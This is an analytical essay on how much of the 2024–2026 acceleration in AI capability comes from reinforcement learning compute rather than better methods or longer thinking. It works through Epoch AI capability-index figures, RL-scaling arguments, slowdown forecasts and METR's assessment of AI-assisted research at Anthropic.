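The trends are in logits, a scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress came with higher spending. The share was much smaller for software and mathematics, although the software result is based on only 13 data points. Price is a rough measure of inference compute because it includes the seller's margin and the cost of hardware.

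The GPQA result depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. When they used only the seven record-setting models, controlling for price did not change the trend. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of price when both rise together, so this is weak evidence against the main result. Still, the "half" figure applies to models that were good value at their price, and may not apply to the record-setting ones.

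The result for Mock AIME looks very different from Ord's 92%, but Ord compared a single model with its predecessor, while Gundlach and colleagues followed a long series of models over 19 months. They too found that spending more at any one time helps a lot with mathematics, with price having nearly three times as large an effect on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. But models at a fixed price also improved very quickly. After about three months, ten cents bought roughly the Mock AIME score that had previously cost a dollar.

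The two findings are compatible if the first reasoning models improved mainly by thinking longer and later models improved mainly in other ways. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may be one of those ways, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of each answer. Distillation could have the same effect, and the price data cannot distinguish its contribution from that of RL.

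### How far the slope argument holds

Ord's view of the first reasoning models is well supported. Most of their improvement disappears when they have to answer briefly, and Epoch AI largely accepts that RL works by making longer thinking useful. His factor of two also seems about right for o1 and o3 on competition mathematics, but it may be wrong for later training methods or other kinds of task.

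The millionfold estimate is much weaker because it combines several rough figures:

2 tenfold increases in pre-training × 1.5 for inference × 2 for RL = 6 tenfold increases in RL

The estimate is very sensitive to the last factor. If RL needs only 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, the estimate falls from a million to about 30,000. If newer methods mean that RL needs only as many as inference, it falls to 1,000. The factor of 1.5 for inference is also uncertain, and nobody outside the companies has the data to narrow the range.

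Even so, RL compute comes out as a substantial input across this range. Tenfold more RL compute has the same effect as using about 2.2 times the pre-training compute at a million to one, and about 4.6 times at 1,000 to one. On these figures, OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 was equivalent to roughly six months to a year of growth in pre-training compute.

### When RL makes longer thinking less useful

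Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply both assume that RL helps a model use a larger token budget. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that RL can instead hinder this. They took three small models that could already reason at length and trained them on mathematics with GRPO. During training, they cut off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and scored it zero if it had not reached an answer. They then tested the models on AIME with much higher token limits.

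The results for one run with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and a training limit of 8,000 tokens were:

| Token limit in the test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

RL raised the score by 41 points at the training limit but lowered it by 22 points at the highest limit. The trained model stopped using the extra tokens. Across three runs like this one, its answers averaged about 6,200 tokens at the highest limit, compared with 27,300 before RL. All 18 main runs (three models, two training limits each, three repeats) showed the same reversal.

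The cause seems to be that training penalised long attempts. When Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on solutions that were naturally short, it still benefited from long thinking. When they used solutions cut off at about 4,000 tokens and forced to a conclusion, it benefited much less, even without any RL. Letting the model give an answer after each cut-off during RL removed almost all of the damage, but also removed the gain at 8,000 tokens. Telling the trained model to keep thinking did not restore its earlier performance on AIME.

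Some of the gain at low token limits came from learning to finish in time. Before RL, 95% of Qwen's AIME attempts hit the 8,000-token limit. On GPQA Diamond with a limit of 4,000 tokens, forcing the model before RL to stop and answer raised its score by 56 points. As with the boxed answers in Gnani.AI's model, RL partly taught the model to deliver answers it could already find.

This makes it harder to interpret any single estimate of how much of a gain came from training and how much from longer thinking. RL would appear to have greatly improved a model in a comparison at 8,000 tokens, but to have made the same model worse in one at 64,000. This also complicates the suggestion that developers could make RL more efficient by controlling the length of attempts, because a tight limit saves compute during training but the model may later gain much less from thinking longer.

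The loss was much smaller outside competition mathematics. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token limit scored only 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its average answer on LiveCodeBench shrank from about 38,000 tokens to 8,300. On these tasks, RL replaced inference compute with almost no loss of accuracy, so comparing only the scores would miss what the RL achieved.

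It is unclear how far this applies to the leading models. The three models that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested have only four to five billion active parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose length limits that cut off many attempts. R1-Zero was allowed much longer attempts during RL, and its answers grew longer. A developer that allows long attempts during RL may therefore avoid most of the damage, but will need more RL compute for the same number of attempts.

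## Adding RL compute to the account: how much of the rise in returns remains

Nobody has published enough figures to calculate how much of the acceleration came from RL compute. The calculation here uses round numbers close to the measured ones to illustrate what different ways of counting would imply. It is not an estimate, and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Nine points to explain

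Suppose the record ECI score rose by 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. Suppose also that the earlier rise had two sources: developers used four times as much training compute each year, and better methods made each unit of compute three times as effective. Together these give 12 times as much effective compute a year, or about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth

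8 / log₂(12) ≈ 2.2 points

Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute more directly. Across three LLaMA families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 of their units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on their scale and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150. One of their units is therefore about 24 ECI points, and doubling compute adds about 2.8 points. The values for the three families range from 2.0 to 3.3, so 2.2 points per doubling is reasonable, if a little low.

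If compute and methods had kept improving at their old rates, the record would have kept rising by 8 points a year. The other 7 points a year are the excess, which adds up to about 9 points over the sixteen months from April 2024 to the release of GPT-5.

### Adding the FLOP together

The simplest way to count RL is to add its FLOP to pre-training FLOP and treat the total as a single input. In Ord's example, where RL grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute between o1 and o3, the total rises by 9%, which is worth about 0.3 points.

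If RL compute keeps growing until it matches pre-training compute, as xAI's chart suggests it did for Grok 4, total training compute is double the pre-training amount. That doubling is worth 2.2 points, about a quarter of the excess, and leaves 7 points that still look like better returns. Even at 3.3 points per doubling, the highest of Ho and colleagues' values, RL would explain only about a third of the excess.

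### Treating RL as a separate input

The alternative is to give RL compute its own term:

capability = 2.2 × log₂(P) + w × 2.2 × log₂(R) + everything else

P is pre-training compute, R is RL compute, and w is the weight of a doubling of RL compute relative to a doubling of pre-training compute. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings and a hundredfold increase is about 6.6, so w is about a third and each doubling of RL compute adds 0.74 points.

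If RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025, as Ord estimates, the RL term contributes about 15 points, more than the whole excess. Taken literally, this would mean progress from everything else slowed after April 2024.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

Adding RL FLOP to other training FLOP gives RL a weight equal to its share of total compute. When that share is 1%, a 10% increase in RL compute raises the total by only 0.1%. Treating RL as a separate term gives it a weight of one third, however small its share. A small increase in RL compute has the same effect under both methods only when RL is a third of all training compute.

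Economists face the same choice when they divide economic growth among its inputs. They usually weight each input by its share of total cost, which works if firms already spend so that an extra dollar brings the same return on every input. AI developers in 2024 were probably far from that point with RL. With a weight of a third and RL compute at 1% of pre-training compute, an extra FLOP of RL is worth 33 times as much as an extra FLOP of pre-training. At 10% it is worth about three times as much, and when the two are equal it is worth a third as much.

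The best division on these assumptions gives RL 25% of total compute. This is within the 20–28% that Shen and colleagues found for their chess models, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Raising RL's share from 1% to 25% without increasing total compute would add about 2.6 points. That would be a real rise in returns, since developers would get more from the same compute, but they could make this change only once.

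The main fault in adding RL FLOP to the total is the assumption that a small input can have only a small effect. Using a separate term for RL compute avoids this mistake but has two other problems.

The weight given to RL compute comes partly from the gains it is supposed to explain. Ord took the slope for RL from the AIME scores of o1 and o3, which are among the models that produced the excess gains. AIME is also a mathematics competition, and RL works best in mathematics, so the weight is probably too high for an index that covers other subjects.

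The second problem is the starting level of RL compute. The formula depends on the ratio of final to initial compute, so it predicts an infinite gain if the initial amount is zero. Much of Ord's millionfold growth comes from OpenAI's chart for o3, which spans a factor of 10,000. o1's training accounts for a factor of 1,000 of that. The ECI trend compares finished models, and a barely trained o1 never held a record.

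A fairer starting point would be the RL in the record-setting models of early 2024. Developers had already trained these with some RL, using human preferences as a reward to make chat models more helpful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) dates this practice from GPT-3.5 onward. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

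If RL compute started at 1% of pre-training compute and reached parity, it grew a hundredfold, which accounts for 4.9 points, or about half of the excess. But some of that 1% was fine-tuning. If RL started at 0.1%, the figure rises to 7.4 points, and at 0.01% it is 9.9. Nobody has published the starting level, and each tenfold change in it moves the result by 2.5 points.

### Checking both methods against released models

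Epoch AI's September 2026 table lets us compare the predictions with three pairs of models for which the growth in RL compute is partly known.

| Change | Actual gain in ECI points | Predicted by adding the FLOP | Predicted by a separate term (weight of a third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

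For DeepSeek, the calculation uses 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3 and 147,000 for R1. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and used the same base model, so little else had time to change. Adding this post-training compute predicts about a fortieth of the actual gain. The 90% intervals for the two scores are wide enough that the true gap could be less than 2 points, but even that would be about ten times the predicted gain.

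The separate term does better for DeepSeek, predicting just over half of the gain. If only a tenth of V3's post-training was RL, the prediction rises to 6.1 points, almost exactly the actual gain. This is not very reassuring, because the method can fit or miss depending on that share, which is unpublished.

The prediction for o3 assumes that RL compute grew from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute. If it grew from 10% to 100%, adding RL FLOP to pre-training FLOP predicts 1.9 points. Methods improving threefold a year would add about another 1.2 points to the separate term's prediction over the four months between the two models, bringing it to 3.7, close to the actual 4.4. But the term's weight came partly from these same two models, so a close prediction is unsurprising.

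The Grok comparison is more independent, and each method explains less than a third of the gain. If Epoch AI's Grok 3 entry is the version without reasoning, RL grew more than tenfold and the separate term should predict a larger gain. The wider range of training problems and the more efficient training that xAI reported could account for much of the remaining gain.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models provide a harder test, because total training compute probably fell. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

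Epoch AI gives two reasons why OpenAI would make the later model with less compute. An extra dollar spent on post-training brought a better return than one spent on pre-training. OpenAI also could not quickly apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because that would have taken more experiments and training tasks. OpenAI was under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

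Epoch AI suggests, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Suppose GPT-5 cost about half as much in total, with $50 million for each stage (these GPT-5 figures are invented). If we add the two stages together, compute halves and the score should fall by about 2 points. If post-training has its own term, cutting pre-training to a quarter lowers the score by 4.5 points and increasing post-training 25-fold raises it by 3.5, so the score should fall by 1 point, whereas it actually rose by 12.

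Five months of ordinary progress in methods would add only about 1.6 points. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from something neither calculation includes, such as the switch to reasoning, longer answers, better tasks or faster progress in methods. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because GPT-4.5 was a poor use of its compute. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt notes that OpenAI probably hadn't applied RL to it very effectively, since RL is inconvenient on such a large model.

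According to an Epoch AI essay on software progress, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth as much training compute. Based on total FLOP, GPT-5 should have scored about 5 points lower than Grok 4, but it scored 3 points higher. Some of this gap presumably comes from differences in the two companies' methods and data, which a single industry-wide trend cannot show.

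### How far the assumptions move the answer

A weight of one-third is at the low end of what people have proposed. If RL needs only as many tenfold increases as longer thinking does for the same gain, its weight is two-thirds. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 says that, with the techniques of late 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. That makes the weight at least 1, though Epoch AI was describing the early stage of scaling.

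| Growth in RL compute | Weight of 1/3 | Weight of 2/3 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 times | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 times | 7.4 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 14.8 | 29.7 | 44.5 |

To explain all 9 points of the excess, RL compute would need to have grown about 6,000-fold with a weight of a third, 77-fold with a weight of two-thirds, or 18-fold with a weight of 1. All three are conceivable, so RL compute can explain the whole excess under suitable assumptions. Using 2.8 points per doubling of pre-training instead of 2.2 would raise every figure in the table by about a quarter.

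The size of the excess is also uncertain. If the old rate was 8 points a year, Epoch AI's interval for the speed-up implies an excess of about 3 to 22 points over sixteen months. At the low end, a tenfold increase in RL compute would explain most of the excess, even with the smallest weight.

The puzzle gets bigger if we also correct the illustration's assumption that training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that most record-setting models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of about 5 times a year, but only for the models that use the most compute, which were often not the best ones. Epoch AI's example is Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that didn't clearly beat its rivals.

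Growth of 1.55 times a year adds about 1.4 points a year, compared with 4.5 for fourfold growth. Over sixteen months, this difference raises the excess by about 4 points, from 9 to 13. A hundredfold increase in RL compute, given a weight of a third, then explains a little over a third of the excess instead of half. So even if RL compute grew very fast, a large part of the rise in returns probably remains unexplained.

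### Research compute and other omissions

Neither method counts the compute that developers use before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a larger sum that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion. Assuming four years would raise the combined total for training and research to $7 billion. The reports came from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

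For the final runs, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking all the low values gives about $130 million, and all the high values about $1.2 billion. For the o-series of reasoning models, Epoch AI could say only that their training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models. With a weight of a third, moving from one end of this range to the other makes a difference of 3.7 points. The best public estimate of the key input therefore leaves more than a third of the excess undetermined.

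Most of OpenAI's research and development compute never went into a released model, but the figures don't clearly show that rapid growth in this hidden part explains the acceleration. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow by a factor of 1.8 in 2025, and FLOP per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to Redwood Research's essay. Together, these give growth of about 2.4 times in FLOP, which is slower than the fourfold growth in the illustration. Counting all research and development compute instead of only final-run compute would therefore show no sudden surge in input, at least for this company in 2025.

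Experiments affect capability only through the methods they lead to. If experimental compute grew while final runs stayed about the same size, methods should have improved faster, which would appear as higher returns to final-run compute.

A company may benefit from experiments that another company paid for. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from publications, rumours or the leaders' models, and skip much of the exploration. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's total. Some of its apparent efficiency may come from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic paid for. But Z.ai, also behind the frontier, devoted about as small a share to final runs as OpenAI did, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

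The formula also omits spending on tasks. Adding a term for it would not be enough, because the weight of RL itself depends on how many good tasks a developer has.

Wilhelm and Kao argue that total FLOP doesn't adequately describe an RL run, because the same total can be split differently among generating attempts, grading them and updating weights. Two runs with equal R can therefore produce different results, even with the same tasks.

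The effect of longer answers is easier to include in the illustration. The early reasoning models' gain was equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute, and Epoch AI credited roughly half of it, on a logarithmic scale, to longer thinking. That half is a factor of 3.2, worth about 3.7 points. Together with the 2.2 points from total FLOP, it accounts for 5.9 of the 9 points and leaves about 3 unexplained.

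It would be wrong to add the same 3.7 points to the result for the separate term. o1 and o3 learned to write longer solutions during RL, so the slope Ord measured for RL probably already includes some of the benefit of longer answers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can misrepresent progress per dollar, because it is hard to tell from a record score how much the model cost to run. When they restricted their data to open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that inference efficiency improved about threefold a year.

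### Estimates that include post-training

Several published estimates of how fast methods improve try to include post-training. They express progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers the period before reasoning models. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 10,000-fold, and better pre-training methods multiplied its effect by about 80, for a combined factor of nearly a million. With post-training included, the estimate is closer to ten million, so post-training contributed a further factor of about 11 over four years, or 1.8 a year.

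In May 2025, Greenblatt guessed that methods overall had been improving about 4.5-fold a year, mostly because of RL and better data, though he admitted that he had no good way to measure the gains and was judging them by eye. He expected compute to grow 3.5-fold a year, which would bring the combined growth to about 16-fold. At 2.2 points per doubling, that is only about 9 points a year on the ECI, well short of the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measured.

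*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. This is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell. Such catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use distillation and already know what works. Reasoning models also became more common over the period, so some of the apparent saving in training compute was a shift to compute used when answering.

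Epoch AI's essay on software progress estimates a rate of about tenfold a year after accounting for all training compute, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. Epoch says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to measure a trend. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, and at Ho and colleagues' 2.8 points per doubling, that rate would produce almost 15 points a year, which matches the measured trend.

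This agreement does not show that better methods caused the acceleration. The estimates that are not guesses are remainders, like Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic quality, so they include the effect of any RL compute left out of the count. A rate of 10 times a year could therefore include a large contribution from uncounted RL compute.

### Was RL an input or a better method?

There is a strong case for treating reasoning training as an advance in method. Epoch AI suggests that the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on the benchmarks it examined, though it assumed that the early reasoning models needed little extra training compute.

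Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5 makes the same case in dollars. With the old techniques, a developer would spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new ones, it could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Post-training spending is unchanged, so the saving comes entirely from using the money better. At 2.2 points per doubling, a tenfold reduction in pre-training compute corresponds to 7.4 points, which is most of the excess in the illustration and close to R1's 6.6-point lead over V3. On this view, the rise in returns was real and should remain after RL compute is added to the account.

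The argument works best for the first reasoning models. It is weaker for the continued rise from o1 to o3 and Grok 4, when RL compute was growing tenfold from one model to the next. A discovery can raise performance once, but keeping the slope steeper requires more discoveries or more of some input. OpenAI credited o3's improvement largely to more RL. Greenblatt agrees that the improvement came mostly from more RL, possibly of better quality, but he also thinks that most progress in the two years before May 2025 came from methods. He found it hard to divide the credit for the gain from o1 to o3, because scaling up RL probably also required building many new environments.

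Method and compute are also hard to separate because some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold with more compute and no new idea. RL on checkable problems may work similarly. The discovery of the method made large gains from RL compute possible, but developers still had to supply the compute.

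We could estimate the effects of RL compute and method separately if we knew how much models would have improved had developers only increased RL compute, keeping the recipe of late 2024, and how much had they only improved the recipe, keeping RL compute at o1's level. The two gains probably wouldn't add up to the actual improvement, because each change makes the other more useful, as the experiments with ScaleRL showed.

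Sources also disagree about how to classify purchased tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a driver of progress separate from compute and algorithms. Epoch AI's essay on software progress includes better data in "software", and so credits it to the same yearly factor as better algorithms. Greenblatt objects to treating environments as algorithms when large numbers of people build them by hand, because a developer can keep accumulating them by spending more money, they don't multiply the effect of all training compute, and they can't be reduced to a few ideas or a small amount of code. If a model generates the environments, he would count that work as training compute.

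Whether a gain came from method or from compute matters because the two have different costs. Once a developer knows a good recipe, it can reuse it for almost nothing, and competitors can often copy it, as DeepSeek did within months of o1. A developer has to pay for RL compute again with each new base model, unless it can transfer the skills by distillation. Later models could therefore keep the gain cheaply if method produced most of the 9 points, but if compute did, each new generation would have to spend as much on RL again just to keep the gain, and more to improve on it.

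## Forecasts of a slowdown after the RL scale-up, and the record so far

If RL compute produced the gains because it was growing from almost nothing, progress should have slowed once RL used about as much compute as pre-training. Several people predicted this slowdown in 2025. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with the record, although nobody outside the companies knows when each developer's RL compute reached that level, or whether all of them have reached it.

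### Why RL stops being cheap at parity

Ord pointed out in October 2025 that if a developer uses one unit of compute for pre-training and one for RL, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. The next tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 11 to 101, or nearly ten times as much. The table also shows how long each step would take if total training compute grew fourfold a year and all the growth went to RL.

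| RL compute relative to pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Time needed at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 1 to 10 times | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 10 to 100 times | 9.2 times | 19 months |

OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in four months. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a step of the same size in RL compute would take more than a year, even if pre-training compute doesn't grow.

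Ord thinks RL compute has already increased a millionfold. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by about a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size and running them on five years of the world's electricity production.

However, the limit applies only to scaling RL alone. By Ord's conversion rate, ten times the RL compute produces about the same gain as 2.2 times the pre-training compute. If the two start out equal, scaling RL this way multiplies total compute by 5.5, while scaling pre-training multiplies it by only 1.6. A sensible developer would therefore go back to scaling pre-training well before it built Ord's data centres.

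### What the forecasters expected

Josh You of Epoch AI made an early version of the forecast in May 2025. If RL compute started near the level of DeepSeek-R1 and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026. After that it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole, roughly fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow. This last step was tentative, because better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress, which could then continue after compute growth slowed. A shortage of suitable problems could also stop RL scaling earlier.

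His date depends on the starting level. He used Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, which was probably about thirty times too high. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and the frontier starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, RL compute reaches the frontier at the end of 2025 with Erdil's figure, and in the summer of 2026 with the lower figure of 2 × 10^22. xAI claimed to have reached parity in July 2025, so the date must also have varied a lot between companies.

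In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but not quite there. He thought another tenfold increase in RL compute might produce one more jump beyond GPT-5, and expected further RL scaling to stop being cheap after that. He did not predict that benchmark scores would stop rising, since developers could still let models think for longer.

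A LessWrong commenter argued in 2025 that METR's time horizons were plausibly growing faster because RL was catching up with pre-training. The commenter expected growth to return to the older trend once RL had caught up, with the episode having moved that trend forward by less than a year. Another LessWrong writer, responding to METR's January 2026 update, expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and a return to the old seven-month doubling time, but thought progress might speed up instead if AI began to help significantly with research.

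Greenblatt's forecast was milder. At the start of 2025 he had thought it plausible that progress that year would be very fast, with time horizons reaching 8 hours by about August. After GPT-5 came out, he calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He thought the data were consistent with a one-time jump when o3 appeared, followed by something closer to the historical rate. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

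None of the forecasters said how much growth in the ECI would slow, but the earlier illustration gives a rough estimate. If a doubling of RL compute is worth a third as much as a doubling of pre-training compute, RL adds about 7.4 points a year when its compute grows tenfold every four months, and 1.5 when it grows fourfold a year. The index's growth should therefore have slowed from about 14 points a year to about 8, close to its pace before April 2024.

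### The capabilities index kept its pace

There was no such slowdown through June 2026. Epoch AI measured a steady gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models, and the record score rose at close to that rate both before and after GPT-5. It rose by 13.4 points, or 14.8 a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. It then rose by 12.5 points, or 14.9 a year, from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

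The agreement is closer than the precision of the data justifies. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. Even 11 is above the illustration's prediction of 8 points a year after parity.

No model in Epoch AI's table beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and mid-August. By then the record was 2 points below the trend line, but still inside the prediction interval. The lull ended soon afterwards. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

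That score is not directly comparable with the September series, because Epoch AI has since refitted the index, lowering GPT-4 from 126 points to 122. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the scale, have the same scores on both versions. The record rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a period that includes the jump to reasoning models, and by about 19 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of December 2026, with an interval of 166 to 176 for a new record.

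The commenter's estimate of less than a year does not hold up well on this index either. If the record had risen by 8.3 points a year from April 2024, it would have been about 146 in June 2026. It was 162.5, two years ahead of that trend. If, more generously, chat models had kept gaining 11 points a year after GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 152, which leaves the reasoning models one year ahead. However, he was writing about time horizons, which have become hard to use.

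### Why time horizons can no longer settle it

According to Globaia, the record time horizon on METR's tasks reached about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. If a model succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks, the suite can barely distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. A slowdown or an acceleration after that point could easily go unnoticed.

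The measurements were already noisy before they reached the limit. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 53 minutes, compared with 41 minutes for o1 a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of roughly 160 days, about what Greenblatt expected. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, released the same month. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the endpoint, the doubling time is about 120 days. METR attributed the upper end of the model's range, more than 20 hours, to noise from too little test data.

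Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter, so the task suite measures them better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes at that level, about the same as older models, and some LessWrong readers thought growth had returned to its old rate after o3. METR then measured 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two measurements used different versions of the task suite, which may explain part of the jump. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, reached 47 minutes.

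Benchmarks may also miss a slowdown in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI to show that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam argues that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy because a program has to be able to score them. His analysis is good evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. It is weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because a few months of data from 2026 cannot show how fast the same measure was rising during the RL scale-up.

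### What could have kept the pace up

The record so far is evidence against the simplest version of the one-time account, in which cheap growth in RL produced the extra speed and nothing replaced it. It is weaker evidence against more careful versions, because Ord expected one more tenfold increase, and if the leading developers reached parity only in the first half of 2026, the models that would show a slowdown had barely started to appear by June.

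Money for larger clusters is one possible replacement. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If spending on training rose with revenue, total compute could grow faster than the fourfold a year that You assumed, and RL compute could grow with it. The LessWrong commenter expected data centres of about a gigawatt to be complete in 2026 and to support larger training runs through 2027. But companies also have to spend revenue on serving customers, and chips take time to arrive.

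Developers may have got more from each unit of RL compute. ScaleRL's steeper curve shows that this is possible, and spending on tasks and environments grew very quickly in 2026. If these improvements mattered most, You's alternative was right and the growth rate of RL compute was never the main constraint, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

Longer thinking seems to have helped, as Ord expected. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation per answer, and these set four of the seven records after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro was 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The standard versions improved by about 12 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026, but the rate is 16.5 if the endpoint is GPT-5.5 Pro. The gaps are smaller than the error ranges of the scores, so this is suggestive evidence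 at best that part of the sustained pace comes from inference.

Some of Anthropic's results fit a return to larger pre-training runs. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new class of models, larger than the Opus series. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released a little later, scored only about 1 point above that trend. A general improvement in methods should have raised both models' scores, so the difference suggests size was important. Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's training compute, and outside estimates are largely guesses.

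If model size explains the jump, it could be another one-time gain. In November 2026, *dprkay's Shortform* replotted Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. That fit is consistent with both a bigger model and faster improvement afterwards.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has sped up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

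The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline includes most of the early RL scale-up, so Anthropic's progress sped up just when it was forecast to slow. Some of the scores come from three unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these models finished training between July and October 2026.

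METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at this company. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Most of that help came from AI working alongside researchers rather than making important contributions alone.

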